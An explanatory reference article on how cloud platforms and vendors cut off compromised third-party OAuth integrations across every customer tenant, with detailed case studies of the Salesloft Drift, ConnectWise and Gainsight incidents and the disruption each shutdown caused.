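# When a platform switches off a third-party app for every customer at once

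## How an app gets access to many customers, and how a platform can end it

Businesses keep customer lists, email, files and calendars on Salesforce, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. These services are called platforms because other companies build software on top of them. A company that makes such software is a vendor, and its app is called an integration once it is connected to a business's data. Integrations back up mailboxes, copy sales leads from one system to another and, increasingly, let AI agents read and change records. Each business has a separate space on the platform, called a tenant, and a popular app may have ongoing access to thousands of tenants.

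When someone breaks into the vendor, the intruder can take over that access. The platform can respond by shutting the app out of every tenant, without needing any customer's permission. Salesforce and Google did this in August 2025 to Drift, a chat tool for company websites. Sometimes the vendor cuts off its own app, as ConnectWise did in October 2026 after someone stole a credential for its Microsoft 365 backup app. Either way, the shutdown affects every customer of the app, including those whose data no intruder has touched.

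### From consent to a data request

Most platforms manage app access through OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give an app limited access without sharing a password. For example, the vendor of a backup app for Microsoft 365 first registers the app with Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. This creates a master record, called the app registration, in the vendor's own tenant. The vendor also sets up an application credential, a secret or certificate that the app uses to prove its identity to Entra.

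Next, an administrator at a customer clicks to connect the app. Entra shows the permissions the vendor has requested, such as reading and writing every mailbox. If the administrator approves, Entra records the permission (the grant) and creates a service principal, which is a local entry for the app in the customer's tenant. From then on, the app can read and write data without anyone signing in (Help Net Security, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*, 2026).

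An app that acts for a particular user typically receives an access token and a refresh token. It attaches the access token, which is short-lived, to each request for data. When the access token expires, the app exchanges the refresh token for a new one, without anyone having to visit the consent screen again. Refresh tokens can last a very long time. Entra's refresh tokens expire by default after 90 days without use, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, so an app that runs every night won't reach that limit. Salesforce's documentation states that, by default, a refresh token works until the user or an administrator revokes it.

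An app that acts under its own identity, as a backup app usually does, does not need a refresh token. It sends its application credential to Entra, specifies a tenant, and gets an access token for that tenant. When the token expires, the app requests another in the same way.

The data request looks much the same in both cases. The app sends its access token to the service that holds the data. That service checks the token without consulting Entra, because each Entra access token contains everything the check needs: its permissions, its expiry time and a signature. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a revocation recorded at the issuer therefore does not reach the data service. Engineers drafted a standard for a shared list of revoked tokens that data services could poll, but the draft expired without adoption. An app can therefore keep working for an hour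 or more after its grant is cancelled.

### Two things a thief can take

A vendor whose app relies on refresh tokens must store at least one for each connected customer. Anyone who copies that store can reach those customers' tenants. The Drift theft was of this type. In its account of attacks on Salesforce customers between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Microsoft describes intruders using compromised Drift credentials to access connection secrets, and then using OAuth tokens in many customers' Salesforce tenants. Revoking the stolen tokens makes them useless, but if the intruder is still inside the vendor's systems, a customer who reconnects adds a new token to the same store.

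The theft of an application credential, as at ConnectWise, works differently because one secret opens every tenant that has admitted the app. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) quotes Huntress, a security firm that monitors small and mid-sized businesses: "The credential works against every tenant the app is consented in". Revoking access tokens achieves very little, because the thief can use the credential to request more. Someone has to cancel the credential or disable the app. A customer can't cancel a vendor's credential, so its only defence is to block the app from its own tenant, which requires knowing about the theft.

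Both thefts are hard for customers to detect because the requests come from an app they approved, using permissions they granted. Microsoft found that the activity often looked the same as the integration's normal activity, and that it triggered none of the usual sign-in alerts.

### The customer's switches

Salesforce gives administrators a page that lists the apps with live tokens in their tenant. Salesforce's *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions* describes separate controls on that page for revoking an app's active sessions and for blocking the app across the organisation. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains that blocking ends all of the app's sessions immediately and prevents new ones, although people with the "Use Any API Client" permission can get past the block. Salesforce advises giving that permission to very few people.

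Salesforce warns that the "Uninstall" option on the same page only removes the policies the customer had set for the app. Users can still reach the app afterward, with fewer restrictions than before.

In Entra, a customer can disable sign-in for the app's service principal, which stops new tokens in that customer's tenant and keeps the settings for later. A customer cannot deactivate a vendor's app altogether because, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026), deactivation works only in the tenant that owns the app.

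Some platforms also let customers revoke tokens in bulk. Buildkite, which runs software builds and tests for other companies, now lets an organisation's administrators revoke existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting support. This includes the administrator's own connections and those that run through remote MCP, a protocol for linking AI models to outside tools. Affected integrations stop working until users authorise them again. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists personal access tokens, agent tokens, browser sessions, and OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token as exceptions. Users can reauthorise an integration straight away, even if the problem at the vendor has not been fixed, so keeping the app out also requires blocking it.

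### Switches that reach every tenant

The best-documented switch of this kind is app deactivation in Microsoft Entra. Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) dates the preview to November 2025 and general availability to February 2026. The app's owner controls the switch, which for a third-party app means the vendor. When the vendor deactivates an app, Entra refuses every new token request from it in all tenants, and users who try to sign in see a message that the owner has disabled it. The app keeps its permissions and configuration, so the vendor can reactivate it with one click. Deleting the app's registration is riskier because the vendor has only 30 days to restore it.

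Deactivating an app doesn't revoke access tokens that Entra has already issued. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* states that these remain valid until they expire, which is usually within an hour, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. That can leave enough time for a scripted attack. In one tenant in the ConnectWise case, according to Help Net Security, an app made itself a global administrator and added new credentials to two other apps within about five minutes.

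Another weakness of the vendor's switch is that it sits inside the vendor's tenant. Any listed owner of the app can turn it back on, so Microsoft recommends removing the owners before deactivating the app. Even then, an intruder with administrator rights at the vendor may be able to reactivate it.

Microsoft can also disable an app itself, using a separate property that marks the app as disabled by Microsoft. This also blocks new tokens in every tenant, preserves the configuration and is reversible. It is platform-wide disabling in the strict sense, because customers can't reconnect and neither they nor the vendor can lift the block. The property's only value for a disabled app indicates a violation of the services agreement, which may cover suspicious, abusive or malicious activity. An honest vendor that has just been breached would therefore get the same label as a fraudulent one.

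Microsoft has a faster cut-off, called continuous access evaluation. Entra and the data service exchange notices of certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account, so the service can refuse a token before it expires. Without it, the wait is 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). It works only if the token carries a particular marker, and tokens issued under the scheme can last up to 28 hours. For apps acting in their own name, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the common gateway to Microsoft 365 data. The same document lists line-of-business apps, which organisations build for their own use, as supported. Customers therefore can't rely on it to stop an outside vendor's app.

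Delisting removes the app from the platform's marketplace, so new customers no longer find it there. Every existing connection keeps working, because the listing plays no part in issuing or checking tokens. To contain a theft, the platform also has to revoke the app's tokens or disable the app.

| Switch | Who holds it | What stops, and how fast | Can the customer reconnect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an app (Salesforce) | Customer | All sessions in one tenant, at once | Yes, after unblocking the app |
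| Disable sign-in (Entra) | Customer | New tokens in one tenant, at once | Yes, after re-enabling sign-in |
| Revoke tokens | Customer or platform | Existing refresh tokens; self-contained access tokens may run to expiry | Often at once |
| Deactivate the app (Entra) | Vendor | New tokens in all tenants, at once; issued tokens run to expiry | Only after the vendor reactivates it |
| Disabled by Microsoft (Entra) | Platform | New tokens in all tenants | Only after Microsoft lifts the block |
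| Delisting | Platform | New customers finding the app in the marketplace | Existing connections never stopped |

How quickly an app can resume service after a block ends depends on whether it needs new grants. If the old grants survive, as they do under Entra's deactivation, service can resume everywhere immediately. If the vendor wants new grants, someone has to approve the app again in each tenant. ConnectWise's chief technology officer estimated that this would take 5 to 10 minutes per tenant (Burke, 2026, *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*). Many of ConnectWise's customers are outside IT firms that look after dozens or hundreds of client businesses. A firm with 200 tenants would need about 17 to 33 hours to approve the app in all of them.

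### What no switch undoes

All of these controls affect only future access, not data that an intruder has already copied. People paste passwords and access keys into support tickets and customer notes, and an intruder who searches a stolen copy for them may get into services unrelated to the original app. Microsoft lists this among the possible results of the Salesforce attacks. Disabling the app doesn't invalidate those passwords and keys, so the customer has to find each one in the copied records and replace it.

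An intruder who controls an app with enough permissions can use it to add a new credential to another app in the tenant, or to give another identity an administrator role. Disabling the first app leaves the new credential working, because it belongs to a different app. The credentials planted in the ConnectWise case had expiry dates in 2028, and one of them was on Huntress's own security app. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes ConnectWise's warning to its customers that disabling its connections "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant". Huntress advised those customers to disable the affected apps without deleting them, and to check every other app in the tenant for recently added credentials.

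Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* argues from this that revocation should be testable, so that someone can confirm after a disconnection that no access remains. That seems right, but the work falls to the customer. ConnectWise said that it couldn't see into its customers' tenants and couldn't do the review for them. The platform is better placed because it runs the system where the changes were made. Even so, it would often struggle to tell a planted credential from one that an administrator had recently added for a good reason.

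### Who knows what

The same split in knowledge affects the decision to switch off an app. In October 2026 the intruder's sign-ins moved through ConnectWise's customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which Help Net Security reports as a sign of a script working down a list. Any one of those tenants showed only an approved app signing in, perhaps from an unusual address. Huntress could see the pattern because it monitors many tenants, and a platform can observe all of them.

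But a platform has little idea what each customer uses the app for. One customer may have connected it for a trial two years ago and forgotten it. Another may depend on it for its only backups, and be halfway through restoring files after a ransomware attack when the platform switches the app off. Each customer knows how it uses the app, but almost nothing about what is happening to the others. A platform that acts alone therefore has good evidence of the threat but mostly cannot see what harm the shutdown will do. If it waits to ask customers, the intruder keeps moving from one to the next.

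## Salesforce and Google cut off Drift, August 2025

Drift is a website chat tool that uses AI to talk to visitors and passes promising ones to the website owner's sales team, usually as leads in Salesforce. Salesloft bought Drift in February 2024 and also sells an older product, also called Salesloft, which sales teams use to plan and log their emails and calls. Both products connected to Salesforce. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools in all, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*.

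In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data out of many Salesforce tenants. The first response was to revoke Drift's tokens, which left customers free to reconnect. Eight days later Salesforce blocked Drift in every tenant, and within a day it also blocked Salesloft's other products, although nobody had found anything wrong with them.

### The theft

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm, to investigate, and published the results in its *Trust Center*, a page for security notices. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around the systems behind Salesloft and Drift. From there, they got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' integrations.

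The intruder misused those tokens in Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large volumes of records, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The intruder tried to hide the exports by deleting the jobs that had produced them, but the logs survived.

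Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a minute-by-minute record of its case. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant on 12 August and spent several days learning how the data was organised and how many requests the tenant allowed. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

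At another company, a day later, less than a minute passed between the login and the deletion of the export job, according to *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026). Monitoring software from Darktrace, Foulger's employer, flagged the activity and recommended disabling the account. But the company had set the software to wait for a person to confirm, and no one could realistically have done so in time.

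Google estimated that the theft had potentially exposed more than 700 organisations. They included security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026). Salesforce's first public notice, on 26 August, referred only to "a small number of customers". Google and Salesforce may have been counting different things, since Google's figure covers organisations the intruder could have reached.

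### 20 August: revocation and an invitation to reconnect

On 20 August all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce stopped working, and Drift disappeared from AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace. The two companies give different accounts of their roles. In its notice that day, Salesloft said it had detected a security issue and "proactively revoked" the connections, and did not mention Salesforce. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) says Salesforce's security teams detected the unusual activity, and Salesloft then revoked the tokens and removed the listing "in collaboration with Salesforce". Larsen and colleagues also describe the revocation as joint, but say Salesforce removed the listing, which seems more likely because Salesforce runs the marketplace.

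It is therefore unclear who decided on the revocation, and the events of 20 August are poor evidence of a platform acting alone.

Customers could undo the revocation in a few clicks, and Salesloft sent a notice asking them to disconnect Drift, reconnect it and approve its access to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that Salesloft did not tell customers at that stage that their tokens had been stolen. Cloudflare had no reason to link the notice to its own data, and learned of the theft only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. For three days, an administrator at a company that had already lost data could therefore have reconnected Drift, believing this was routine maintenance.

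Reconnecting was risky because nobody yet knew how the intruder had got in or whether they could still access Drift's stored tokens. Salesloft later said that Mandiant started work on 26 August, six days after customers received instructions to reconnect. The cause of the breach was still unknown on 1 September.

The intruder seems to have kept some access. In its final summary, Salesloft dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so it continued for more than two weeks after the revocation. Foulger adds that the intruder created at least one new user account in early September, though little activity came from it.

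No public report describes anyone misusing a token issued after 20 August. Cloudflare saw nothing from the intruder after 17 August, and the last misuse that Google dated was on 18 August. As far as is publicly known, neither the revocation nor the later blocks interrupted a theft in progress. The case for blocking Drift therefore depends on what the intruder might have done next.

I think the case for a block was already strong on 20 August. The revocation had just disconnected every customer, so a block at the same moment would have done little further harm, and only to customers who would otherwise have reconnected during the following week. It would also have prevented customers from giving new tokens to a vendor whose breach was still unexplained. The best argument for waiting is that a block publicly marks the vendor as unsafe, and Salesforce may have believed that the problem ended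 with the stolen tokens. But Salesforce didn't know how the thief had got them, so it had little basis for that belief.

The revocation covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce. Drift also held tokens for other services, and Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them.

### 28 August: Google and Salesforce block Drift

That assurance was wrong. On 9 August the intruder had used tokens from a feature called Drift Email to get into a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts, as Google confirmed on 28 August. Two days before that confirmation, in the first version of their report, Larsen and colleagues had passed on Salesloft's view that the campaign affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce.

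After confirming the misuse, Google revoked the Drift Email tokens, disabled the link between Workspace and Drift, and began notifying the administrators of the affected accounts. Because the link was also disabled, customers could not immediately replace their revoked tokens, which Salesforce customers had been able to do.

The 19 days also show that a platform can't detect everything, even when it can see every tenant. An intruder who opens only a few mailboxes leaves very little pattern to find. Google may have found the misuse only because the Salesforce thefts gave it a reason to examine Drift.

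Salesforce disabled Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August, which was still the evening of 27 August in California, and announced it half an hour later. Salesforce also blocked Drift from Slack, its workplace chat service, and Pardot, its marketing tool. Customers could no longer connect Drift at all. Salesloft told its customers that Salesforce had notified it of the decision, so the decision was clearly Salesforce's.

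Salesforce called the block a precaution and acknowledged that it might cause disruption. It has not said publicly what had changed since 20 August, and it declined to answer CyberScoop's questions. The most likely reason for the block is that the breach was turning out to be larger than Salesloft had thought. By then, Salesloft was advising customers to replace any API keys (fixed access codes) they had used to connect Drift to other services. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that organisations should treat any Drift integration, on any platform, as potentially compromised.

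The blocks by Google and Salesforce didn't protect data held by other services. Every other service that accepted Drift's tokens had to decide for itself whether to block them. If a customer had connected Drift to a service with an API key, Salesloft couldn't cancel the key, so the customer had to cancel it in that service.

### The block widens to Salesloft's other products

At 19:16 UTC the same day, 15 hours after disabling Drift, Salesforce announced that it had disabled every integration with Salesloft's technologies. The only reason it gave was that its teams were still assessing the situation.

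The wider block seems to have surprised at least part of Salesloft. According to Salesloft's outage log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), the company was still investigating reports of disconnections 43 minutes after Salesforce's announcement, and took about three hours to tell customers that Salesforce had "elected" to disable the integrations. Salesforce may have warned someone at Salesloft privately, but if so, the warning hadn't reached the people who ran the status page.

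Salesloft objected cautiously, saying that the investigation had found no malicious activity in the Salesloft product's integrations and no sign that they were at risk. That was probably an honest account of the evidence, but the investigation was only days old, and the lack of evidence when Salesforce acted was largely because it was unfinished. Salesloft had hired Mandiant to examine Drift, and only afterwards asked it to examine the Salesloft product and check that the two were properly separated.

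Salesforce also had reason to doubt what Salesloft told it. Salesloft had said that the incident affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce, but Google showed that this was false on the day of the wider block. The reassurance about the Salesloft product also came from Salesloft, which still couldn't explain how the intruder had got in.

Cloudflare, one of the victims, had already made a similar choice. After learning of the theft, it disconnected every third-party app from its Salesforce tenant and removed all Salesloft software from its systems. It then reconnected the other vendors' apps one at a time with new credentials. On 2 September it advised other organisations to disconnect everything made by Salesloft. Cloudflare had to bear the disruption this caused, so its decision is some evidence that Salesforce's wider block was not excessive. But Cloudflare was deciding only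 for itself, while Salesforce's block applied to every Salesloft customer, including those that had never used Drift.

The day after the block, Salesloft published a list of what had stopped working for those customers. Emails and calls made through Salesloft no longer appeared in Salesforce. Changes to contacts, accounts and sales opportunities no longer synced in either direction, and automatic rules that depended on those changes did not run. Managers lost access to the screens for tracking deals and forecasting sales.

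The rest of the product kept working. Salespeople could still send emails, make and record calls, book meetings, and upload new contacts from a spreadsheet. Salesloft's AI agents, which research potential customers and draft emails, continued to use the data received from Salesforce before the block. For most sales teams, the block would have been a serious nuisance, but much less harmful than losing a backup service during a recovery.

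Mandiant found that the intruder had done "limited reconnaissance" in the Salesloft product's environment between March and June, but it found no evidence that the intruder had gone further. It verified that the product was technically separate from Drift. It also searched Salesloft's production systems, staff computers and email platform and found no evidence of compromise.

The wider block turned out to be a false positive. The Salesloft product was not compromised, and its customers went without the Salesforce connection for ten days. I still think the decision was reasonable at the time, because the same company owned both products and the intruder's route was unknown. Mandiant later confirmed that the intruder had at least looked at the Salesloft product's environment. But Salesforce handled the announcement badly. Customers had to wait until the next day for a list of what had broken,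 and the list came from Salesloft. Salesforce could have given Salesloft an hour's notice to prepare one, though this would have left the connection open for that hour.

### Mandiant's review and the return of Salesloft

Salesforce lifted the block on 7 September for all of Salesloft's products except Drift. It said the decision followed remediation by Salesloft that Mandiant had "independently validated". In its earlier notices, Salesforce had told customers only that the block would last "until further notice", without mentioning outside validation or any other condition for lifting it.

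The timing suggests that Mandiant's findings were decisive. According to Salesloft's update on the investigation, Mandiant had concluded by 6 September that the evidence supported containment of the incident and that the two products were separate. Salesforce restored the connections the next day, although Mandiant's investigation continued until 30 September. That seems sensible, because to readmit the Salesloft product, Salesforce needed to know whether the intruder was in it or could reach it from Drift, and it could leave the remaining questions about Drift until later.

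Mandiant's review was not fully independent. Salesloft chose Mandiant and was its client, and Mandiant's parent company, Google, had itself just cut off Drift. A platform that relies on such a review is trusting the reviewer's reputation and that the vendor gave the reviewer full access. Still, Mandiant was much better placed than Salesforce to inspect Salesloft's systems, and Salesforce had little reason to accept Salesloft's word alone.

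Customers had to wait for syncing to resume after Salesforce lifted the block, because the two systems had run separately for ten days and their records no longer matched. A salesperson might have updated a contact in Salesloft while a colleague changed the same contact in Salesforce, and someone had to decide which version to keep. Salesloft contacted each customer to reconcile the data before turning that customer's syncing back on. In a post on Salesloft's community forum, *SalesLoft SalesForce Integration Restored* (2025), one customer's administrator praised Salesloft's communication but was still working to restore syncing, contact records and logged activities on 8 September. Salesloft marked the outage as resolved on 29 October, more than seven weeks after the block ended.

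### Stolen secrets after the cut-off

The passwords and keys in the copied data still worked after the blocks. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases, found 104 tokens for its services, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and faced an extortion demand. SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reported that the stolen data came partly from Zendesk, Grubhub's customer support system, and linked the break-in to credentials stolen in the Drift attacks. If that is right, the intruders used those credentials to reach a service that Salesforce's block could not have protected.

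Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and customer support for other businesses, confirmed a breach in March 2026. A criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed to have taken a petabyte of data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the group told BleepingComputer that it got in using Google Cloud credentials it found in data stolen in the Drift breach.

Both links are uncertain. The account of the Telus break-in comes from the criminals, who gain from sounding capable, and the Grubhub link comes from unnamed sources. It is also unclear whether ShinyHunters carried out the Drift theft. In September 2025 Austin Larsen, who led Google's report, told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence of it. Microsoft's research of July 2026 more strongly suggests a connection. The Hacker News reports that it includes the Drift theft in a series of campaigns whose methods match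 the group's. Whoever was responsible, an earlier block would have prevented this later harm only if it had come before the copying, which had ended by 20 August as far as anyone knows.

### What became of Drift

Salesloft itself took Drift completely offline at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September, eight days after the Salesforce block, to strengthen its security. The chat windows on customers' websites stopped loading. By then Salesloft had also replaced the central keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. Drift came back on 16 September, and Salesloft began restoring its outside integrations one by one.

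Salesforce did not readmit it. By 30 September Mandiant had verified the repairs to Drift and identified no ongoing compromise there. This resembled the validation that Salesforce had cited when it restored the Salesloft product, yet the block on Drift remained. In February 2026 a Salesforce spokesperson confirmed that Drift was still excluded, according to IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?*

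Salesforce may have had good reason to hold Drift to a higher standard than the Salesloft product, because the intruder had been inside Drift's environment and had only looked around the Salesloft product's. But Salesforce never published that standard. A vendor in this position can't tell what it still has to fix, and its customers don't know whether to wait or buy something else.

Salesloft merged with the sales software maker Clari in December 2025. In March 2026 the combined company, Clari + Salesloft, announced the "gradual sunset" of Drift and said it would refer Drift's customers to 1mind, which makes AI sales agents. The company presented this as a move to newer technology and did not mention the breach or the block in its announcement.

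It is hard to say how much the block contributed. Chat tools of Drift's generation already faced competition from more capable AI agents, and the breach would have hurt Drift's reputation even if Salesforce had readmitted it in September. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* warned that security worries could slow adoption of the merged company's products. But a tool for turning website visitors into Salesforce leads loses much of its value when it can't connect to Salesforce, and Drift was cut off for at least five months before its owner gave up on it.

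Salesforce marked its advisory as resolved on 17 June 2026. In the advisory's last update on Drift, from September 2025, the app was still disabled "until further notice". On 26 June 2026, TBelevska (2026) told Drift's remaining customers that it still had no firm end date, in *Drift is sunsetting*, a post on the forum of the rival company Intercom.

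## Salesforce cuts off Gainsight, November 2025

On 19 November 2025, less than three months after blocking Drift, Salesforce revoked the tokens of all Gainsight's apps and removed the apps from AppExchange. Gainsight makes software that helps companies keep their existing customers. Its main product stayed disconnected for almost three weeks, and several of its other connections took longer to return.

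Salesforce had good reason to act, because someone was using stolen Gainsight tokens at the time. But most of the customers who lost the service probably had no data stolen. Gainsight posted updates almost daily and its customers replied on its forum, so the harm the cut-off caused them is unusually well documented.

### What Gainsight does

Gainsight's main product, Customer Success, is for staff who look after customers once a sale is made. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* lists onboarding, adoption, retention and renewal among the tasks the product helps manage. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, uses it to score the health of each customer relationship, flag customers at risk and automate some routine work.

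Much of the data in Gainsight comes from Salesforce. According to GitLab's *Using Gainsight as a CSM*, renewal dates, revenue and subscription details sync from Salesforce every day, and contacts sync in both directions. GitLab strongly recommends that its staff open Gainsight from inside Salesforce. If the connection breaks, an account manager preparing for a renewal has to work from old figures or look up current ones by hand.

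Gainsight also sells several smaller products that can connect to Salesforce. They include Skilljar and Northpass for customer training, Customer Communities for online forums, PX for tracking how people use a product, and an AI tool called Staircase.

### Old tokens and a new theft

On the afternoon of 19 November, California time, Salesforce told Gainsight about suspicious requests to its systems. The requests carried tokens belonging to Gainsight's connector but came from internet addresses Gainsight didn't use. Salesforce initially named three affected customers and gave Gainsight a longer list on 21 November, according to the *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* archive (2025) by Brent Krempges, Gainsight's chief customer officer.

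That evening, Salesforce announced that it had revoked all access and refresh tokens for Gainsight's apps and temporarily delisted the apps, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Gainsight first logged connection failures on its status page at 03:53 UTC on 20 November, and 40 minutes later it identified Salesforce's revocation as the cause (*Salesforce Connection Restoration*, 2025).

This was in effect a platform-wide block, although Salesforce described it as a revocation and a delisting. Customers could not reconnect Gainsight's apps until Salesforce approved them again. With Drift, Salesforce had let customers reconnect for eight days before it blocked the app.

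In Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, chief technology officer Prem Parameswaran later explained what the investigators had found. On 20 November, someone claiming to be behind the attack emailed a file of 285 Salesforce tokens to Mandiant, which Gainsight had just hired. The tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. The intruder had tested about 250 of them in bulk on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, and used the working ones between 16 and 19 November.

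Nobody knows how the intruder got the tokens. They may have leaked from Gainsight or from somewhere outside its control. Gainsight's logs went back only one year, and Mandiant found no sign in them of an active intruder or the original theft. ShinyHunters claimed it had used secrets from the Drift breach to get into Gainsight. The age of the tokens makes this doubtful, because a thief who copied Gainsight's live token store in 2025 should also have gotten newer ones.

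Salesforce was clearly right to revoke the tokens. The intruder was still using them that day, so the revocation probably interrupted a theft in progress. No one has shown that this happened with Drift. Gainsight's Parameswaran called the revocation "the appropriate response to limit further exposure". Gainsight had a motive to be polite because it depends on Salesforce's goodwill, but its own findings support the statement. Some of the tokens had been valid for years and would have stayed valid until someone revoked them.

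It is less clear whether the block needed to last three weeks. Once Salesforce had revoked the stolen tokens, the block protected customers only if an intruder was still inside Gainsight and could steal the replacements. Mandiant found no evidence of that, so customers could probably have reconnected much sooner. Salesforce couldn't have known this in November, and after Drift it had good reason to wait for an investigation.

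A narrower block that accepted the app's tokens only from Gainsight's own addresses might have worked in the meantime. It would have stopped the suspicious requests, which came from outside Gainsight's network. CyberScoop's *Gainsight CEO downplays impact of attack that spread to Salesforce environments* reports that Okta, a maker of sign-in software, used such a rule to stop an attempted attack through Drift. However, the rule must be set up manually with the vendor's cooperation, and it would not stop an intruder working from inside Gainsight's systems.

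### How many customers lost data?

Google said it knew of "more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances", according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). An instance is roughly what this reference calls a tenant. A few days later, Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of "only a handful of customers who had their data affected".

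A Gainsight spokesperson told CyberScoop that the number of customers with compromised tokens was different from the number whose data was affected. An intruder can test a customer's token with a single request and copy nothing of value. That customer is still potentially affected, even if the intruder never returns.

Parameswaran's figures fit this explanation. The intruder tested about 250 tokens, which is close to Google's count. ShinyHunters' claim of 285 Salesforce instances, reported in teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts*, matches the number of tokens in the file. The group was probably counting every token it held, including those that no longer worked. By late November, only about 23% of the 285 tokens, or roughly 66, still existed in Gainsight's systems. More than 66 may have worked, because a token that Gainsight had replaced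 could still have been valid at Salesforce.

Gainsight's "handful" is still a weak figure, because it was a provisional count from 25 November and Gainsight had an interest in keeping it low. Gainsight also couldn't check it independently, since the misuse took place on Salesforce's systems and Gainsight relied on Salesforce and Mandiant to identify victims. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, later told its members that Salesforce had confirmed unauthorised access to sensitive data between 23 October and 19 November. Some data may therefore have been copied weeks before the main burst of activity.

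Even on the higher count, most Gainsight customers were probably not affected. Gainsight has more than 1,000 customers, according to Briefly's *Salesforce data once again leaked via third-party application*. If that is roughly right, around four in five had no known link to the stolen tokens, but those that used Gainsight with Salesforce still lost the connection.

### What stopped working

Gainsight could no longer read or write Salesforce data. The notice *Salesforce–Gainsight Connected App Incident* (revathimenon, 2025) lists the functions affected on the first day. Data stopped syncing, and any report or automatic rule that used Salesforce data failed. The outage also disrupted staff task lists, activity records, automated customer emails and the screen for managing renewals.

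Some functions failed even though they didn't need Salesforce. Gainsight's system switches off a rule after five consecutive failures, and it had switched off many overnight. Engineers got the rules and reports unrelated to Salesforce running again on 20 November, and the next day they restored automated email programs that didn't use Salesforce data. Customers could collect survey responses throughout.

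Many users also had trouble logging in. The first notice said customers could still sign in through Salesforce, but Krempges soon explained that Salesforce had disabled this too. Users could sign in directly on Gainsight's own login page only after their administrator had enabled it.

The other workarounds took more effort. Staff could enter new sales leads directly in Salesforce. Gainsight suggested exporting urgent data from Salesforce by other means, uploading it to Amazon's S3 storage service and pointing Gainsight's rules at the copy. On 1 December, 12 days into the outage, Ganapathi's *Business Continuity Support During Our Security Advisory Investigation* (2025) offered customers help setting up such routes. The options were data lakes, spreadsheet files sent to S3, Gainsight's programming interfaces and middleware.

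Customers with spare engineers could use these routes, and Gainsight asked applicants whether they had engineers available. A small team without engineers would have had to wait or update records by hand. On 4 December, on the recommendation of its security advisers, Gainsight itself disabled S3 connections whose access keys dated from before January 2025. This was sensible, but some customers then had to repair a connection they might have been using as a workaround.

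### Seven weeks of reconnection

Mandiant finished its work on 5 December. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) says Mandiant verified many repairs, including new credentials for Salesforce and other services, compulsory multifactor authentication and better logging. Gainsight shared the findings with Salesforce, which approved the main connection on 10 December.

The other connections returned over the following month. The dates below come mainly from Gainsight's status log and are in UTC.

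| Connection | Stopped | Available again | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Success to Salesforce | 20 November | 10 December | 20 |
| HubSpot | 20 November | 18 December | 28 |
| Gong | By 22 November | 19 December | At least 27 |
| Sign-in through Salesforce for mobile apps and browser extensions | 20 November | 20 December | 30 |
| Zendesk | 21 November | 25 December | 34 |
| PX to Salesforce | By 26 November | 27 December | At least 31 |

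Salesforce had approved all the packages that customers needed by 7 January 2026, 48 days after the outage began. Gainsight kept the incident open until 18 March, according to *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025) by Pingoru, which tracks status pages. The incident was open for 118 days in total, but the main product was working again for most of that time.

After approval, customers still had to take steps to restore the service. For the main product, Gainsight recommended that a Salesforce administrator install a new package, and then someone at the customer had to reauthorise the connection. Administrators who couldn't install the package quickly could give an existing user an extra permission instead. Gainsight had also turned off syncing for automated email programs that used Salesforce data, so that its customers' customers would not receive messages based on old records. Administrators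 had to review those programs and switch them back on.

The *Gainsight PX Salesforce Integration Restoration Guide* (Brown, 2025) gave PX customers a similar list of tasks: bring together a PX administrator and a Salesforce administrator, install a package, approve the connection, record their settings, run a sync and check the data in both systems. Customers with a lot of data could expect the systems to take longer to catch up.

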